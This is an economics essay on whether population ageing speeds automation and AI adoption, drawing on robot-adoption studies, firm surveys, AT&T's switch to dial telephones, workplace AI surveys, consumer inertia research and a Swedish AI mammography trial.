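Surveys of AI use measure what individual workers do, but employers decide whether to buy machines that do the work instead. A shortage of workers makes those machines more attractive, so ageing might speed up automation even where older staff are slow to learn new tools.

The idea is older than computers. As Nguyen notes, historians have linked higher wages in nineteenth-century America to its factories mechanising faster than Britain's. The best modern evidence comes from *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), which covers industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and assemble in factories.

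### Why a shortage of welders sells robots

Their model has two kinds of worker. Middle-aged workers, a group that includes the young, do production tasks that need strength and dexterity, and older workers do support work such as supervision, sales and accounts. American census data show a similar but less clear-cut split. The number of blue-collar workers per white-collar or service worker drops sharply from about age 50 or 55.

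When a population ages, production workers become scarce relative to everyone else and their pay rises. A firm gives a task to a machine when:

*W* / *A* > *P*

Here *W* is the yearly cost of a production worker, *A* is how much of the task a worker does compared with one machine, and *P* is the yearly cost of the machine. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run and does as much as one welder, so *A* is 1. The firm hires a welder if welders cost $45,000 a year, but buys the robot if retirements push that cost to $55,000.

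Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent robots, so the model predicts that ageing countries will develop more automation technology as well as buy more of it. This is called induced automation.

### Robots in 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the number of people aged 56 and over per 100 people aged 21 to 55, using the United Nations' projection for 2025. Their robot data ended in 2014, but robots last about 12 years, so a firm that bought one in 2013 had to think about who would be available to work in 2025.

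They compared this measure with the number of robots 60 countries each added per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014, allowing for region, income, population, schooling and the initial age of the population. A country that aged by ten points more than another added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three. Germany aged by roughly 20 points more than the United States, which accounts for about half the difference in the robots they added.

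Industry could also shape a country's age structure, since booming factories might attract young migrants and failing ones might lose them. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument, which is a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. A fall in births in the 1970s leaves a country with few 45-year-olds in 2020, but parents in the 1970s weren't choosing family size based on future robot use. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates and estimated the effect using only the predicted part. It came out slightly larger than before.

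Birth rates are an imperfect instrument because countries where they fell early may also have educated more women or built up export industries sooner, and either could lead to more robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for changes in schooling and women's employment, the estimate without the instrument fell by about a quarter but remained clearly above zero.

Two other checks support a causal link between ageing and robot adoption. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, though it probably would if some lasting national trait explained both. Countries also tended to add robots faster in the period when they were ageing faster, either 1993 to 2005 or 2005 to 2014. This second check is harder to judge because the article prints identical figures for the estimates with and without the instrument, which looks like a typesetting error.

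### 35 percent or nearly half?

Ageing alone explains 35 percent of the variation between countries in robot adoption, according to MIT News' summary of research by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In the introduction to their article, they first write "close to a half" and then, a few paragraphs later, about 35 percent.

The article's detailed results show that ageing alone explains 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption. Adding each country's region raises this to 48 percent, but that figure reflects both factors. Ageing also explains about 50 percent of the variation in robot exports. Either result may be the source of the larger figure given for adoption.

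Even that figure is a correlation between ageing and robots, and some of the 35 percent could reflect income or industry. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, which has changed between versions of the paper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 draft of *Demographics and Automation*, ten points of ageing went with 0.9 more robots per thousand workers instead of 1.6, and ageing explained a quarter of the gap between Germany and the United States instead of half. Giving more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors raises that share to 80 percent, the figure MIT News quotes.

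### Which machines, and where

If countries buy robots because production workers are scarce, ageing should also increase purchases of other machines that replace those workers, but not of other equipment. Trade data for 129 countries fit this. Ageing countries imported relatively more numerically controlled machines, automatic welders and looms, but not relatively more computers, vending machines or manual machine tools.

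As expected, the link between ageing and robot installation was also stronger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers. A ten-point increase in ageing was associated with 0.25 more robots installed per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on these workers, and 0.05 more in textiles, which rely on them much less.

Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots for each area of the United States, so they looked for integrators, firms that install and maintain robots and tend to set up near their customers. About 20 percent of the country's 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market, had one. Ten points of ageing raised the chance of having one by 6.45 percentage points when they used past birth rates as the instrument. Without the instrument, the increase was only about 1.5 points and hard to distinguish from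 zero, so the local result depends almost entirely on the instrument. The simple comparison may well hide the effect, because Americans move between areas far more than people move between countries, and young workers tend to go where the jobs are.

Ageing in a few countries may also speed automation elsewhere. A 20-point increase in ageing roughly doubled robots' share of a country's exports of machinery and other industrial inputs. More than 80 percent of the 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. A car factory in a country with a younger population can buy a robot that German or Japanese engineers designed because welders were scarce in their own countries.

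### Robot densities now

The table shows Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures for 2014 beside 2024 robot densities from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 industrial workers, 2014 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 197 | 1,220 |
| Germany | 171 | 449 |
| Japan | 138 | 446 |
| United States | 84 | 307 |

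The rise between the columns is misleading because the 2014 figures also count workers in mining, construction and utilities, where robots are rare. The countries rank in the same order in both years. The American figure comes from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*, which puts the world average at 132. IFR's newest release, *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), has the same top three, and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) ranks Sweden fifth, ahead of the United States.

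The old-age dependency ratio predicts this order badly. South Korea and the United States had the same ratio in 2024, but South Korea had four times as many robots per manufacturing employee. Japan's ratio was much higher than South Korea's, and its robot density was about a third as high. Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure does better for South Korea because it tracks how fast the workforce is ageing, and no country in their sample was ageing faster. They also found that the ratio of people over 65 to people under 65 did not help explain robot use once they accounted for the ratio of older to middle-aged people of working age. South Korea specialises in electronics and cars, two of the industries best suited to robots, so age is unlikely to be the whole reason for its lead. The link between ageing and robots held when Acemoglu and Restrepo limited South Korea's influence on the results, though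 it was weaker in some versions of the analysis.

The main result leaves out Japan, the oldest large country, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) stopped counting some Japanese machines as robots in 2000, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable.

### What 89,380 firms said they had changed

Robots are a narrow kind of automation. Nguyen's IMF study examines whether firms in older countries also adopt other kinds, including AI. In surveys between 2022 and 2025, the World Bank asked the firms to describe, in their own words, any recent improvements to how they worked.

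About 14,000 of the 89,380 firms gave an answer. Nguyen had Claude, Anthropic's language model, sort the answers into three groups: explicit AI, automation or robots without any mention of AI, and neither. A Moldovan toy maker that used AI to automate assembly went into the AI group, and a German firm that used robots for welding went into the automation group. New ordering software counted as neither. The AI and automation groups together had 1,656 firms, or 1.9 percent of the full sample. Nguyen also sorted 50 answers by hand and agreed with Claude on 45.

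He compared firms of similar size and sector in countries in the same region with similar income and internet use. He estimated that adoption was 0.6 percentage points higher for every ten more older people per 100 of working age, which is about 30 percent of the average rate. Firm size mattered more, as firms with at least 100 employees were 1.9 points more likely to adopt than those with fewer than 20.

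Nguyen's instrument resembles the one for robots. He took the number of people in each age group in 2000 and applied worldwide survival rates to predict each country's old-age ratio in 2025. People who were 40 to 44 in 2000 are 65 to 69 in 2025, whatever has happened to the economy since. With this instrument the effect of ten points rose from 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points in the type of model he used for the comparison. (These numbers follow from his published coefficients. The paper's text gives values a tenth as large, apparently through a slip with the decimal point.)

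The instrument removes the influence of recent migration and of differences in how long people live, but not every other difference between countries that had many middle-aged people in 2000 and countries that did not. Nguyen acknowledges that the estimate is still biased if a country's age structure in 2000 reflected its institutions or schools, and these affect adoption today.

He also checked whether firms in older countries are short of workers. They were more likely to name an inadequately educated workforce as their biggest obstacle, and they paid higher wages than firms in younger countries with similar income per person. But their output per worker was higher by about the same proportion, so labour cost them no more as a share of sales. The growth rate of the working-age population, which measures a shrinking workforce more directly than the old-age ratio, did not predict adoption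 in the expected way. On this evidence, older countries adopt more, but a shortage of workers is only one possible reason.

### Products for customers who are short of staff

Firms may also sell automation to others. Nguyen sorted descriptions of new products in the same way and found 589 firms that offered a product that used AI or automation, such as a self-service till in Georgia. Where the old-age ratio was ten points higher, the share of firms offering such products was about 0.2 percentage points higher, again roughly 30 percent above the average rate.

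Only 82 firms both made the products and had automated their own work. Ageing also affected products about as much in services as in manufacturing. Nguyen suggests that firms in older countries develop these products for customers who can't find enough workers.

The survey answers describe the product, not the buyer, so this explanation is a guess. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered a similar explanation for robots, that older people want more automated goods and services. They doubted it because ageing countries did not import more vending or laundry machines.

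### How far the firm evidence reaches

The average effect hides large differences between firms. In the table, an estimate is "clear" if, with no real effect, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of getting one at least that far from zero, and "borderline" if the chance would be between 5 and 10 percent.

| Firms | Extra adoption for ten more points on the old-age ratio | How clear |
|---|---|---|
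| All firms | 0.6 points | Clear |
| Manufacturing | 1.2 | Clear |
| Services | 0.3 | Not clear |
| Fewer than 20 employees | 0.3 | Borderline |
| 20 to 99 employees | 0.5 | Not clear |
| 100 employees or more | 1.6 | Clear |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | Borderline |
| Middle-income countries | 0.7 | Clear |
| Advanced economies | 0.7 | Not clear |
| All firms, explicit AI only | 0.1 | Borderline |

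The effect is strongest in manufacturing and in large firms, which can spread the cost of installing and adapting machines over more output. When Nguyen weighted the sample to match each country's actual mix of firms, most of which are small, the effect of ten points fell to about 0.3 points and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. A typical firm therefore responds little to ageing, if at all. This matters less for a country's output than for its number of adopters, because large firms produce a disproportionate share of output.

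For advanced economies, the data fit anything from about 1.4 points less adoption to 2.8 points more. Nguyen points out that nearly all these countries already have old populations, so there is little difference between them to measure. He also reports that the main result holds without the "high-income OECD" countries, but that group contains only the United States and Canada, so this check is weak evidence about rich countries in general. Japan did not take part in the surveys and is missing here too.

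The evidence is weakest for AI itself. Only 221 of the 1,656 adopters mentioned AI in describing how they worked. The rest described automation or robots, so the main finding is mostly about the kind of machine that Acemoglu and Restrepo had already studied. Services firms were more likely than manufacturers to mention AI, but Nguyen did not report whether ageing affects AI adoption more in one sector than the other.

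### From factory floors to offices

A shortage of welders is weak evidence about whether a firm will automate support work such as accounting. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing even gives firms less reason to automate support work, because older workers do it and their labour becomes more plentiful and cheaper.

The model leaves out retirement, though. Firms lose accountants to retirement just as they lose welders. If ageing makes every kind of worker scarcer, as Nguyen assumes, it should encourage firms to automate office work as well. So far the evidence for this is weak. Ageing had no detectable effect on imports of computers, and its effect on automation in services was unclear.

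The price of AI is another reason to doubt that ageing speeds up automation. A shortage of workers changes a firm's decision only when the machine costs about as much as the worker. In the welding example, a $10,000 rise in pay was enough to make the robot worthwhile. Suppose an AI system can do all the work of an invoice clerk for $2,000 a year. If the clerk costs $40,000 in a young country and $50,000 in an old one, firms in both countries will want the AI, so ageing makes no difference. Ageing would matter more if firms had to spend heavily on adapting to the system or on robots for physical work.

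In the model, the effect of ageing on automation depends on whether it makes the workers that a machine replaces scarcer. Robots in American factories mainly displaced people aged 35 to 54. If AI mostly replaces junior office staff, as the fall in hiring of Americans aged 22 to 25 may suggest, countries with few young people have the most to gain from it. South Korea has far fewer new workers for its size than the United States, so a Korean firm that struggles to recruit graduates has a stronger reason to use AI for graduates' work. This might partly explain why AI use is higher in South Korea, but not why it is lower in Japan, which also has few young people. Acemoglu and Restrepo noted in 2021 that economists had done little research on automating work outside production.

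### A higher level is not a faster spread

Even where ageing clearly raises adoption, it may not make adoption grow much faster in percentage terms. Among the 60 countries in the robot study, the faster-ageing half went from 0.87 robots per thousand workers in 1993 to 5.05 in 2014, and the slower-ageing half went from 0.40 to 1.90. The faster-ageing half added nearly three times as many robots per worker, but its robot density grew by 8.7 percent a year, against 7.7 percent in the other half. At steady growth rates, the faster-ageing half would have reached 1.90 in about 2002, 12 years before the slower-ageing half.

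These averages are not adjusted for income or industry. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for both, they found that robot numbers grew by a larger percentage in countries that aged faster, so ageing probably speeds their spread somewhat. But recent figures don't show younger countries falling behind. The United States installed 38,400 robots in 2025, up 12 percent, according to IFR's *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). Installations worldwide rose 11 percent.

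A head start is also worth less time when a technology spreads quickly. Suppose an older country has 30 percent more adopters than a younger one, Nguyen's estimate for ten points on the old-age ratio, and adoption grows at the same rate in both. The older country's lead in years is then:

lead = *D* × log₂(1.3) ≈ 0.38 × *D*

Here *D* is the number of years adoption takes to double. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the world's stock of robots grew by 9 percent in 2025. At that rate the stock doubles in about eight years, so the lead would be about three years. If AI adoption doubled every year, the lead would be less than five months.

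Populations age slowly. Nguyen cites a United Nations projection that the world's old-age ratio will rise by about ten points between 2025 and 2050, and estimates that this would add 0.6 percentage points to adoption over those 25 years. The share of American workers using AI at work has recently been rising by about 5.5 points a year. Nguyen's figure counts firms rather than workers, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap.

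Automation prompted by ageing has not produced rapid growth in output either. Between 1995 and 2007, ten points of ageing was associated with about 16 percent more growth in output per worker in the industries best suited to robots than in the least suited, or a little over 1 percentage point a year. Across all industries, output per worker was about 2 percent lower, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If the number of robots worldwide kept growing at its 2025 rate, there would be only 2.2 times as many after nine years, whereas a takeoff would raise output about tenfold in that time.

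## Do firms hold back capable AI, and does an older workforce make them slower?

A firm that decides to automate may still need years to do it, because a new machine has to fit the rest of the business. Automatic telephone equipment had existed since 1889, but AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, began replacing its local operators with it in 1919 and finished in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains the delay using census records, thousands of old newspaper pages and the company's archives.

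### How AT&T replaced its operators

In the first telephone systems, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine that made the connection automatically.

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. By 1917 the machines matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T's engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The company's first dial telephones came into use in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of the network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. It reached the last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island, California, in June 1978.

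The machines could do the job from about 1917, and half of the network had dial service by about 1936, so the median lag τ was roughly 19 years.

Besides connecting calls, operators helped callers who did not know a number, timed each call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T solved this by matching letters to the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to make new telephones, print new directories and rewire its exchanges, some of which needed new buildings. It hired mechanics, used newspapers, radio and cinemas to teach the public to dial, and asked regulators to approve new prices.

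Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why AT&T could not just swap the switchboard for a machine. Take an activity such as billing, which depends on how the firm connects calls. Its cost is:

cost = 1 − (*α*/2) × (how many of the two tasks are automatic) − *β* × (1 if both tasks use the same method, otherwise 0)

Here *α* is the saving from automating both tasks, and *β* is the extra saving when the two fit together. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. If people do both tasks, the cost is 0.85. If the firm automates only the switchboard, the cost rises to 0.90, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator at that task. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. The firm gains only by automating both tasks together, which requires a much larger investment.

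Even after AT&T had learned how to convert an exchange, small towns had little reason to switch to dial. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. Operators struggled with this in large cities but coped well in small places. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched. Much of the 60-year wait was therefore reasonable, because the machines would not yet have paid for themselves.

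Some small companies had introduced dialing much earlier. A Richmond Fed article on economic history reports that about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers could dial their own calls in 1910. All of them used independent companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

The age of AT&T's workforce can't explain the delay. Operators made up about 65 percent of the telephone industry's workers in 1920, and the vast majority were young women. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not switch to dial any earlier, even though AT&T's managers worried about a shortage of operators and scarce labour might be expected to speed up automation. City size was the main predictor of when a city switched.

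American regulation is also unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone exchanges and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But in all three countries a single organisation ran most or all of the network, and competition might have sped up automation.

Some technologies require less reorganisation than this. American farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. An office worker can likewise open a chatbot in a browser without asking another department to change anything, but an insurer that wants AI to handle claims from start to finish has to change its records, its approval rules and the way it deals with complaints.

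### Why some workplaces use AI more

Even chatbots spread faster when employers encourage people to use them. In their surveys of the United States and six European countries, Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer encouraged AI use, provided AI tools or offered training. Among workers who had received neither tools nor training, 47 percent of those whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Among workers who had received tools but no encouragement or training, 21 percent used AI. Training made no difference once the economists accounted for encouragement and tools.

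They then added encouragement to their analysis of why Europeans use AI less than Americans. Encouragement alone accounted for 80 percent of the average gap of 10.9 percentage points. Together with the mix of workers and firms, it accounted for more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries and 67 percent in the United Kingdom.

That leaves only about 2 points for age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size combined. They accounted for 6.1 points before the calculation included encouragement, so part of their apparent effect probably came from differences in what employers did. In the United States, 42 percent of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy.

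The pattern is similar in individual workers' answers. Within each country, age, education and sex together explained 9–14 percent of the variation in who used AI. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raised this to 16–19 percent, and adding encouragement raised it to 42–47 percent.

Well-managed firms tend to encourage AI more. Bick and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 20 percent of firms in the best-managed tenth used AI, compared with 2 percent in the worst-managed tenth. In their own data, employees used AI more at firms that rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance, but this difference disappeared once they accounted for encouragement, tools and training.

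These correlations probably overstate what a manager could achieve just by encouraging people to use AI. Employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is useful, and workers who already use it are more likely to notice that their employer approves.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, puts more weight on the workers themselves. He used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI for their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. People used it more in occupations where it could help with more of the tasks. This relationship was stronger among graduates, people whose jobs involved a lot of analysis and problem-solving, and employees who had a say in decisions at work. It was no stronger in large workplaces than in small ones.

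The two studies may disagree partly because of timing. In early 2024 many workers had started using AI on their own, and by 2026 more employers had a policy on it. Personal computers entered offices in a similar way. The MIT economist Mert Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, cites a 1983 magazine report that employees were buying them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies." His list of reasons why firms adopt technology late includes poor information, regulation, the cost of reorganising, weak competition and a preference for waiting until the benefits are clearer, but not the age of the workforce.

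### More use, but little more output

Adoption by employers does not guarantee a quick economic effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots could help a great deal, such as accounting, journalism and teaching. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent allowed it and only 6 percent banned it.

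Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one for their job. Where employers encouraged and supplied chatbots and trained people to use them, 93 percent had used one for their job. At these workplaces, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

Yet users' pay and recorded hours changed no differently from those of similar workers who did not use chatbots. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT came out. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

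Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI. Teachers, for example, had to work out whether pupils had written their own homework. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and another 26 percent was fitting AI into the workplace. AT&T spent years on a similar reorganisation.

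A firm can produce more with the same staff at the same wages, so data on pay and hours can miss gains in output. Bick and colleagues found that European industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more total productivity growth over periods ending in 2024, although they do not claim AI caused the difference. The Danish survey also covers only chatbots, so it can't show what happened when firms began using AI agents that carry out whole tasks.

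Programmers were among the first to use such agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

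| Stage of the work | Amount after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Someone still had to review the changes, combine them and decide whether the software was ready.

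Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they cannot replace each other at all. In a simplified version with a single stage, in which code and review matter equally:

output = (0.5 × *c*⁻³ + 0.5 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human review, both relative to their starting levels. If code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and review stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent, because human review would still limit it.

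The extra software has not attracted many more users either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four online marketplaces the economists studied, but total use of new apps has not risen in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have had a larger effect.

No term in the formula depends on the reviewer's age. How firms organise the work may matter more. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a research review, found that open-source software developers had reorganised their work around AI, while traditional companies often changed little even when individual employees became more productive.

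### Do firms with older workers adopt AI later?

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption between 2021 and 2025 with the ages of workers in 24 industries across 15 European Union countries. They measured age in 2019, so AI could not have influenced it. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and between industries, so a rich country or a technical industry would not distort the result.

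Adoption was highest where workers aged 25 to 49 were most common, and lower where more workers were under 25 or where more were 50 and over. Cette and colleagues suggest that workers in the middle group have more experience than younger ones and worry less about losing their tasks to AI. The pattern was much weaker in industries where AI could help with more of the work, so age might matter less as AI becomes useful in more industries.

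This result seems to conflict with Nguyen's finding that firms in countries with more older people were slightly more likely to automate. But most of the adopters he counted described automation or robots rather than AI, so both findings could be right.

### Do older owners and managers wait longer?

The age of the person in charge may matter more than the age of the staff, especially in a small firm where the owner chooses the software. JPMorganChase's *The AI adoption gap* (2026) uses payments from American business accounts at Chase to identify the small firms that were paying for AI services at the end of 2025.

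| Generation of the youngest owner | Born | Firms paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 1997–2013 | 18.6% |
| Millennials | 1980–1996 | 22.1% |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 16.9% |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 10.3% |

Firms owned by Baby Boomers were less than half as likely to pay for AI as those owned by Millennials. This could slow adoption across the economy, because more than half of American business owners are 55 or older. But the figures don't account for business type or size. A 68-year-old plumber with no employees may have less use for AI than a 35-year-old who runs a marketing agency. The figures also exclude owners who use only free tools.

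In the same data, the share of male-owned firms paying for AI rose from 6.1 percent in early 2023 to 19.7 percent at the end of 2025. If it rose steadily, it passed the Baby Boomers' 10.3 percent around the start of 2024, so Baby Boomer owners were roughly two years behind male owners as a whole. If adoption sped up over the period, the delay was shorter.

Managers in large companies can promote AI without using it much themselves. Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, reports that American chief executives and other business leaders use AI less often on average than their workers, while using rewards and pressure to get employees to adopt it.

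Age still seems to make some difference among managers. Cette and colleagues cite a study of Japanese firms where those with chief executives under 50 were more inclined to adopt AI. Workplace Insight's *AI adoption exposes generational divide in management, research finds* reports that managers under 40 were quicker to take up AI than older ones in an October 2025 survey for KEDGE, a French business school.

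In a survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, 38 percent of employers said that at least three-quarters of their staff used AI every day, but only 22 percent said this of their staff aged 40 and over.

However, Cette and colleagues cite research at a multinational company in which more experienced and more senior employees were more willing to accept AI, and a Korean study with a similar result. Accepting AI is easier than using it well, but these findings make it less likely that older staff are a major source of resistance.

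### Fewer new firms

Ageing also reduces the number of new firms, which can organise themselves around AI from the start. According to the Minneapolis Fed's summary of Engbom's research, the ageing of the American workforce accounts for 40 percent of the fall in new firm creation between 1986 and 2016, and more than 60 percent of the fall in the rate at which jobs move between employers. One reason is that older workers earn higher wages, which makes starting a firm and hiring people more expensive. These estimates come from a model, but it closely matches how often Americans of different ages change jobs.

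The economy needs new firms less if existing ones reorganise, just as it needed young workers less if older ones learned. Suppose new firms that use AI fully take over 3 percent of the output other firms still produce each year in a younger country, and 2 percent in an older one. If existing firms never reorganise, AI-using firms will account for half of output after 23 years in the younger country and 35 years in the older one. If 10 percent of the remaining firms also reorganise each year, the times fall to 5.3 and 5.8 years.

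Danish evidence suggests that older firms are not far behind younger ones. Humlum and Vestergaard found that a firm was only 1.4 percentage points less likely to encourage chatbot use than one ten years younger, against an average of 43 percent. If a shortage of new firms made the average firm five years older, encouragement would fall by about 0.7 points. All the firm characteristics they could observe, including age, size and productivity, explained only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. Most of the variation had other sources, perhaps the views of individual managers.

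### How much of the delay comes from age

Age probably accounts for a small part of firms' slowness with AI. If all small American firms had been as likely to pay for AI as those owned by Millennials, 78 percent would still not have been paying for it at the end of 2025. Younger owners face many of the same obstacles as older ones, and some may have sensibly decided that AI is not yet worth the cost.

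Age could matter more if older managers are less likely to encourage AI use, because some of the large effect of encouragement would then be an effect of age. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 47 percent of workers whose employers encouraged AI used it, compared with 10 percent of those without encouragement. If ageing management lowered the share of workers with an encouraging employer by 10 points, the share using AI would fall by 3.7 points, even if encouragement caused that whole difference. AI use among American workers rose by about that much in the eight months between the survey's two rounds.

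## Can customers, professions and voters limit AI that works?

A firm with capable AI, willing staff and an enthusiastic manager still depends on people outside it. Customers have to accept the new service. In fields such as medicine and transport, regulators and professional bodies have to allow it. Voters can also elect governments that restrict it.

### Customers who stay with what they know

People often keep buying the same product even when a rival offers something better, which economists call consumer inertia. Bornstein (2021), in *Entry and Profits in an Aging Economy*, measured it using the purchase records of about 160,000 American households from 2004 to 2015. He grouped the households by the age of the household head and estimated how often each group made a fresh choice instead of repeating its last one.

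Households headed by someone aged 20 to 34 were about 20 percentage points more likely than older ones to make a fresh choice, and almost twice as likely to switch products. Both estimates are consistent with young households reconsidering about 42 percent of their choices each year and older ones about 22 percent. The gap appeared in more than 95 percent of the product groups studied. Age made much less difference among households headed by someone over 34.

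The share of young households in the adult population fell from a peak of 38 percent in the 1980s to 28 percent in 2015. Based on the figures above, this decline means that half of all choices come up for reconsideration in about 2.2 years instead of 2.0. In a country with no young households, this would take 2.8 years. Ageing customers could therefore delay a new product by months, if people treat AI services as they treat groceries. People may be slower to change their doctor or bank.

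Customer inertia hurts new firms more, because they start with no customers. In Bornstein's model, established firms raise prices because some of their customers will stay anyway, while a new firm has to keep its prices low for years to attract customers. Fewer people then find it worthwhile to start a firm. The share of American workers employed by firms up to five years old fell from 20 percent in the late 1980s to 10 percent, and in the model ageing customers account for about three of those ten points. In a newer version, Bornstein (2025) estimates that ageing explains 20 to 30 percent of both the decline in young firms and the rise in profits.

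These estimates matter for AI only if it has to reach customers through new firms. A start-up that offers insurance run entirely by AI has to persuade people to leave their present insurer, but that insurer can use the same AI to process claims without asking its customers to change anything. Customers' reluctance to switch also protects the insurer's sales while it reorganises, although it weakens the pressure to do so.

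Angelini and Brès (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Aging Consumers*, argue that an ageing population weakens competition between sellers as people move from youth into middle age, but strengthens it once they retire. In their model, middle-aged people are loyal to brands and too busy to compare prices, while retired people are just as loyal but have time to look for the cheapest seller.

Testing this requires separating the age of an industry's customers from the age of its workers, since both change when a country ages. The test uses industries that sell abroad, because when a foreign market ages, an exporter's customers grow older while its workforce stays the same. Industries whose foreign customers became more middle-aged had higher prices and profit shares and produced less, as the model predicts.

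Angelini and Brès estimate that this effect peaked in the mid-2010s, when it lowered American GDP by 1.2 percent, and that it has shrunk since as the baby boomers retire. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow by 1.2 percent in under three weeks.

### Spending on care

Ageing also changes what people buy. Older households tend to spend more on medicines, treatment and help at home, and less on commuting and children. Angelini and Brès treat this shift in spending between industries as separate from the effect on competition, and cite earlier work on it by Cravino and colleagues.

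Aging shifts spending toward health and care slowly. Suppose people over 65 spend 15 percent of their money on health and care and everyone else spends 5 percent. If older people do a fifth of all spending, health and care take 7 percent of the total. If their share grows to 30 percent, which might take decades, health and care take 8 percent. But the extra money goes to an industry where professional rules are strict and much of the work needs a person in the room, so care could become a weak link that holds down total output.

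Older people may also want care from a person. In a survey by Careium, a company that sells care technology, the most common concern was that technology would reduce human contact, which 65 percent of respondents feared. Some older people in Britain and Germany thought that digital healthcare might make their lives harder. This is weak evidence about older people's views of AI, because the questions were about digital care in general and younger people might have the same fear. The wish for human contact also matters more for some tasks than for others. Someone who wants a nurse to visit may not mind if software plans the nurse's route or reads an X-ray.

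### From a successful trial to routine screening

Patients don't have to learn anything new when AI is used in breast cancer screening. They attend the same appointment, and only the reading of the mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, changes. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply.

A Swedish trial tested whether AI could share this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women, whom researchers randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for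 them.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive cancers among these | 75 | 89 |

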